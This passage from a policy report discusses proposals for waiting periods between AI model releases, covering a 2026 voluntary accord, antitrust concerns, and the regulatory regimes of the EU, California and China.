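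On September 29, 2026, six leading US AI companies joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors might make a company's tests more reliable, but the accord does not require companies to leave any time between models.

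Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 would go further, but it would limit models' abilities rather than set a waiting period between releases. Companies could release any number of models below each limit, and could pass a limit as soon as their safeguards were ready. The proposal would help with delayed harms only if the required evidence included studies of people who had used earlier models for months.

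US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers would face less antitrust risk if a legislature imposed the wait, which Amodei has asked for in the case of self-improvement.

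Qi's conclusion that fewer competitors would mean later and safer releases also conflicts more deeply with competition policy, since antitrust authorities usually want more competitors. Adding a third firm to the example above, with the two followers splitting the remaining 40% of the market, moves release from 2.61 months to 1.04 and lowers quality from 0.41 to 0.19. The calculation holds the leader's share at 60% however many rivals there are, so it probably overstates the effect. It also leaves out other harms of concentration, such as higher prices and the danger that one company's undetected fault would reach nearly everyone.

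### Legal requirements

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to require months of public observation between releases of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on the market, and requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose safety information, but according to Qi it does not require them to test a model's quality. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with stricter safety requirements in 2024.

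China comes closest to a mandatory delay. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. By October 2025, regulators had approved thousands of filings. Qi considers this a real example of a delay with the model frozen, and accepts that its effect on quality is unknown. Officials assess the service before the public uses it, so they can't learn from the delay how months of use affect people.

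Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks, miclchen notes. Those four weeks are longer than outside testers had with most of the recent models in the compilation, but they cover only expert examination before release.

A national law requiring a soak would apply only where that country could enforce it. Developers might release elsewhere first, as Meta and others have sometimes done because of European data protection rules. Users in the regulated country could still download open-weight models from abroad. A government could more easily require developers to keep an old version available for a randomly chosen holdout group, since they could then release the new version to everyone else on the same day as their rivals.
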